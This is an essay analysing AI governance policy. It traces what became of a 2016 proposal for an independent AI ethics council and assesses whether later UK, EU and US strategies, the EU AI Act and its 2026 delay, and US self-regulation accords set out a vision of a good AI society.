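The committee also made 20 recommendations for assessing, developing, encouraging and supporting good AI. Policymakers could carry out some directly, while other groups would lead the rest.

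This is more useful to the welfare office than dignity alone, because explicability requires that somebody can explain the score and that somebody answers for it. *AI4People* also discusses the harm of using AI too little, for instance because of badly designed regulation. The 2018 paper hardly mentions this harm. Dignity is less central in *AI4People*, however. It still helps to frame the opportunities that AI offers, but among the principles it appears under beneficence, next to well-being and the health of the planet.

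Brent Mittelstadt, another of the five authors, criticised this approach in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He argued that the principles of medical ethics work because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have duties to them. They also have a long professional history, tested methods for putting principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that can punish misconduct.

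A doctor owes a duty to the patient, but in the welfare case, the company that builds the scoring program works for the welfare office. Its engineers could sincerely accept all five principles and still have no professional duty to the claimants. The proposed council has a similar weakness, because advice on principles would change little without institutions that could enforce them.

### What happened to the UK commission

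The Alan Turing Institute, the proposed host of the UK commission, responded in a letter dated 21 October 2016, nine days after the committee's report. According to Tech Monitor, the institute's chief executive, Alan Wilson, wrote that it would very much welcome the chance to lead the commission's creation.

All five authors were affiliated with the institute, which was also funding Cath's doctorate. They write that their two-part proposal builds on their research group's work there and at Oxford. Their praise for the commission was therefore not disinterested, though that does not make it wrong.

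The Government did not take up the recommendation. Its reply was published on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. Ministers answered that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the subject, according to a May 2018 UK Parliament report on algorithms. The leaders of that work, quoted by the Royal Society (2017), welcomed the Government's intention to draw on expertise. But the parliamentary report found that the academies' study, published in June 2017, dealt with data protection and not with algorithms more generally.

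Cath and colleagues submitted their paper on 20 January 2017, four days after the UK Government's reply came out. They left out official responses but added a footnote about the European Parliament's vote in February. They could have added a similar note to inform readers that the UK Government had already chosen not to take up the commission they were praising.

In November 2017 the Government announced a different body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, with £9 million of funding. It would advise on the governance of data and AI, and ministers planned to give it a basis in law. The Commons committee welcomed the Centre and asked that the law require it to report to Parliament every year.

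The centre was the closest the UK came to the kind of council that Cath and colleagues had in mind. Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* describes its 2018 launch as an attempt at a collaborative, multi-stakeholder approach, with an independent board from several disciplines. But the centre remained part of a government department, and successive governments changed it repeatedly:

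- In a statement to the UK Parliament in September 2021, ministers changed its role and the membership of its board, and called for more active support for responsible innovation.
- In September 2023 the Government closed the board without a public announcement and turned to a pool of outside experts. The Record reported that the idea of an independent body with legal powers of scrutiny seemed to have fallen out of favour with ministers.
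- In February 2024 the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The official notice, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, explained that the new name reflected its mission more accurately.
- In January 2025 the Government divided its work between several teams, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explains.

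The unit had about 33 staff in its last full financial year before the division. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that in July 2026 the Government abolished the department that had absorbed the unit's work. The minister for AI moved to the Cabinet Office that month.

This history is the best available evidence on whether a government can create an independent adviser and then leave it alone. The UK Government promised to establish the centre in law but never did, so ministers could rename it and divide it up without new legislation. Cath and colleagues insist that their council should be independent, but they propose no law or treaty to protect that independence.

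### The EU agency and later international bodies

The EU's proposed robotics agency was never created either. The committee's draft had called for it, but the resolution that the European Parliament adopted only asked the Commission to consider it. The nearest equivalent is the European AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024. The office has a stronger role than the agency would have had, because it helps enforce the EU's AI Act, but it is part of the Commission, not a separate agency.

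Governments have set up several international bodies that resemble parts of the proposed council. The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with 15 members, including the US, the UK and the EU, and brought together experts from research, industry, civil society and government. In 2024 it merged its work with the OECD's.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, which is one way to choose council members, a question Cath and colleagues left open. The panel summarises evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but does not prescribe policy. The dialogue is a forum for governments and other groups, and the Assembly scheduled its first two meetings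 for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

Together the two UN bodies come closer to the proposal than anything before them, but neither has the task of describing the society that AI should help create, which Cath and colleagues put first. They also have to get governments to listen. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based.

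## Whether later US, EU and UK strategies contain such a vision

Cath and colleagues' test is worth applying again because governments have published many AI strategies since 2016 and the EU has passed an AI law. A government passes if it tells the public what kind of society it wants AI to help create and explains how it will combine responsibility, cooperation and values to get there.

### The EU and the US in 2021

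In their follow-up study, Roberts and colleagues compared the EU and the US but left out the UK. They asked three questions:

- What does each government mean by a good AI society, and what does it give up by choosing that vision?
- How far is each government achieving its aims?
- What do the differences mean for transatlantic cooperation?

Two of the seven authors, Taddeo and Floridi, had also written the 2018 paper, so this was not a fully independent reassessment.

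Roberts and colleagues found that the EU had improved greatly. Its policymakers now treated AI as separate from robotics and had made transparency and accountability explicit requirements. In 2018 the European Commission had set out to strengthen industry, prepare for social and economic change, and create a legal and ethical framework. A group of 52 experts then wrote ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and the well-being of future generations. In 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban a few uses of AI and regulate high-risk ones. Roberts and colleagues judged that this amounted to a coherent long-term vision based on values such as dignity, privacy and democracy.

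In their account, the US vision was about national competitiveness. The first Trump administration initially said it did not intend to write a national plan, but launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019. In November 2020 the White House issued guidance to federal agencies that stressed the danger of regulating too much. Congress then put much of the programme into law.

Roberts and colleagues objected that the US had left the governance of AI largely to companies, which could put their own interests ahead of citizens'. Without outside oversight, a company can adopt superficial ethical measures, or choose whichever ethical framework justifies what it already does. They took Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell as a sign that internal critics have little power once they challenge a company's basic practices. They also found that US officials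 defined "American values" differently in different documents. They concluded that the EU's approach was ethically superior because it put protecting citizens' rights first.

The 2021 study used a looser standard than the 2018 paper. Cath and colleagues did not accept an implicit view of AI's role in society as a vision, but the later study counted a preference for light regulation and national leadership as one. By that standard, the Obama administration's 2016 report also had a vision, since it treated innovation as good for society. The finding that the US had acquired a vision is therefore due more to the change of standard than to a change in US policy. The finding about the EU is stronger, because the Commission had connected its values to specific duties and proposed a way to enforce them.

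Even so, the authors found three gaps in the EU's plans:

- **Environmental costs:** The EU wanted to use AI to protect the environment, but did not address the greenhouse gas emissions from training AI models.
- **Group privacy:** EU law protects individuals. It gives no separate protection to a group, such as the residents of one district, whom a company profiles collectively.
- **Society-wide risks:** The draft law dealt with systems that manipulate individuals, but not with the possibility that recommender systems might polarise public debate as a whole.

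They also doubted that the EU would achieve its aims equally in all member states. Finland, for example, ranked 55 places above Croatia in an index of governments' readiness for AI.

*European Strategy on AI* (Foffano, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2020) raises similar doubts. It examines the national strategies of 15 EU countries, 11 of which gave usable figures for planned spending. The strategies followed the Commission's three priorities, but few governments had set aside money for social aims. Belgium planned to invest at least €1 billion in AI by 2030. The Netherlands offered €2.3 million for work on explainable, socially aware and responsible AI. Five governments wanted to set up ethics committees, but none gave details of the resources for them.

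Foffano and colleagues counted only spending with a stated amount, so they may have missed work that governments paid for from general budgets. Their results still suggest that the Commission held the vision more than the member states did.

### The EU after the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its purposes, set out in Article 1, include promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, improving the EU's internal market, supporting innovation, and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

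The Act is strongest on responsibility. A program that helps a welfare office decide whether to stop someone's payments counts as high-risk. The company that builds it has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data and design it so that people can oversee it. The welfare office has to put trained staff in charge of that oversight and, before it first uses the program, assess the effects on fundamental rights. A claimant who loses her payments can ask the office to explain what part the program played in the decision.

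On cooperation, the Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the Commission, and creates a forum in which industry, researchers and civil society can advise them. European standards bodies turn the Act's general duties into technical specifications. Roberts and colleagues thought the standards bodies' role was a weakness of the draft, because the specifications involve choices about values and interest groups struggle to take part in writing them. They also criticised the draft for letting most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. Both features survived in the final law.

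Legislators partly closed two of the three gaps. Article 1 lists environmental protection among the things the Act should safeguard, and developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must generally document how much energy the models use. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. The Act still contains no right to group privacy, and it excludes military AI, another subject on which the 2021 study found no developed EU position.

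The EU then delayed the part of the law that matters most to the welfare claimant. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for systems like the welfare program will start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for other types of high-risk system will start on 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

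The delay had a practical reason, as the technical standards were not ready, and it does not change the EU's stated aims. But it weakens the 2021 verdict of Roberts and colleagues, who expected the Act to strengthen the EU's ethical lead by providing a robust way to enforce rules on high-risk uses. More than ten years after the European Parliament committee's draft report, companies and public bodies still do not have to meet most of those rules. If the EU postpones them again, it will be hard to believe that protecting rights takes priority over reducing costs for business.

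The EU comes closest to having a vision of a good society, because it has connected its values to duties for particular organisations. It has described the society it wants less fully. The AI Act limits what companies and officials may do to people with AI, but does not specify how far schools, hospitals or welfare offices should depend on AI.

### The United States: winning a race

The second Trump administration openly seeks "global dominance" in AI, and its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by describing a race to achieve it. The plan gives private companies the leading role. The government's main tasks are to remove regulations that slow companies down, make it easier to build data centres and power plants, and help companies export American AI to allies.

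The White House also states its values explicitly. It wants AI systems to respect free speech and be free from ideological bias, and describes American workers as central to its policy. It promises new medicines and materials, a higher standard of living and a "golden age of human flourishing".

If the aim is to win a race, it makes sense for companies to lead, regulators to keep out of their way and allies to buy American products. But dominance only describes a country's position relative to others. A country could achieve it with widely shared prosperity or mass unemployment, and with strong or weak protection for people assessed using AI systems.

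The plan's most specific promise about society is that AI will complement people's work rather than replace it. Citizens could hold the government to this. The administration proposes to study the labour market and retrain workers, but does not require companies to do anything to keep the promise.

In the week the plan came out, *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, described it as focused largely on near-term actions and not on long-term vision. The paper did not treat this as necessarily a fault, because the White House had adopted many recommendations from the more than 10,000 responses to its public consultation. The administration presented the plan as a set of goals for "near-term execution".

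US policy on safety has since become less hands-off. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of certain advanced models before their release. On his first day back in office, 17 months earlier, he had revoked an order by President Biden that placed requirements on developers.

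The administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked the president to publish it. The secrecy matters for the test because the public cannot judge a division of responsibility without seeing it.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that makes self-regulation the official response to a series of alarming safety failures. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the pact "morally binding".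 The pact refers only vaguely to possible future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it just a start.

The administration has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

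The 2021 criticism of US reliance on the private sector has therefore held up well. Outside auditors could address part of it, but AI companies will choose and pay them. In 2021, Roberts and colleagues cited credit rating agencies before the 2007–2008 financial crisis as an example of failed self-regulation. Those agencies earned much of their income from the firms whose products they rated, and AI auditors could face a similar conflict of interest.

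### The United Kingdom: many regulators and a missing law

The UK Government decided in 2018 that existing regulators should each deal with AI in their own field. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) found it difficult to identify a coherent UK vision in the years that followed, apart from the idea that regulators and devolved governments should make their own decisions. Scotland published its own AI strategy six months before the UK-wide one. Taddeo and Floridi again co-wrote the paper.

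The UK's National AI Strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan to keep the country a "global AI superpower" and give it the world's most trusted and pro-innovation system of AI governance. A white paper in March 2023 added five principles for regulators to apply, including fairness, transparency and a way for people to contest decisions, but ministers gave the regulators no new powers or money to do so.

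Roberts and colleagues saw advantages in this approach. A medical regulator knows more about medical AI than a general AI regulator would, and the UK's financial regulator had pioneered "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision. Governments around the world have copied the idea.

But the paper argued that ministers were undermining the approach by weakening regulators in the name of innovation. It also questioned whether the approach could cope with general-purpose AI, which affects many sectors at once. Since international companies would often follow EU rules anyway, it warned that the UK might become a "reluctant follower" instead of a leader.

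This warning now looks too pessimistic in one area, AI safety. Later in 2023 the Government set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks from AI and hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where the US and China signed a declaration. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the UK as a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety, but with limited international leverage. The EU's delay also means British companies have fewer EU rules to follow for now.

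The AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, focuses mainly on economic growth and better public services. Its recommendations cover computing power, data, skills, AI adoption in the public and private sectors, and support for British AI companies. In his introduction, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that Britain should "shape the AI revolution rather than wait to see how it shapes us".

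This is very close to Cath and colleagues' argument for government leadership. But the plan is much more specific about how to get more AI than about what kind of society AI should shape. Kyle wanted the country to seize AI's opportunities "fairly", but that word doesn't specify who should gain or what the Government would do if only a few did.

Responsibility is the least settled part of UK policy. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful AI systems, but Ritchie and colleagues reported in July 2025 that it had not yet done so. The department that published the plan has since been abolished, so responsibility has also moved within government. The UK has an explicit economic ambition, a set of principles and respected work on safety, but ministers have not connected them in a single account.

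### Transatlantic cooperation

In 2021 Roberts and colleagues doubted that the EU and the US would cooperate deeply on AI governance, even under Biden. The EU wanted to depend less on American technology companies, while the US wanted open markets for them. The researchers hoped that enforceable US rules on ethical AI would bring the two sides closer together.

The doubt was justified, and the hope has not come true. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the US delegation rejected global governance of AI in favour of national "AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

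The three governments can still agree on growth. They all belong to the G20 group of major economies, whose members endorsed non-binding principles in September 2026 that favour light regulation and discourage new regulatory agencies. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Information Centre, 2026), a G20 text from the same month, begins with AI's promise for productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Where the two sides have moved closer, they have mostly moved towards the American position.

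### Visions of competitiveness, or separate measures?

On one reading of these strategies, governments now have visions, but of competitiveness and national security. The US fits this reading best. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) notes that the administration treats dominance in AI as a foundation of national security, and most of the administration's measures follow from that aim. The UK's wish to be an AI superpower and the EU's decision to delay costly duties also support this reading.

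The other reading is that governments still have only separate measures, as Cath and colleagues found in the reports of 2016. This reading fits the UK better. Its sandboxes, safety research and data centre plans may all be useful, but they are compatible with very different societies. The EU fits neither reading well, because its law expresses a view of how organisations should treat people that does not depend on winning a race.

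Defenders of competitiveness have a good reply to critics who call it the wrong kind of aim, which is that a government has to secure its country's position in AI before it can choose a good AI society. A country that relies on foreign companies for its most important AI systems may be unable to decide how they work or what values they reflect. The EU's pursuit of "digital sovereignty" rests on this concern, and Roberts and colleagues agreed that Europe needs stronger technology companies if it wants AI to reflect European values.

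But the ability to choose is only a precondition, because a government that gains it still has to decide who should benefit from AI, which decisions people should keep for themselves and who answers for harm. Collingridge's dilemma of control is also a reason to state social aims before the race is over, even if governments have to revise them later.
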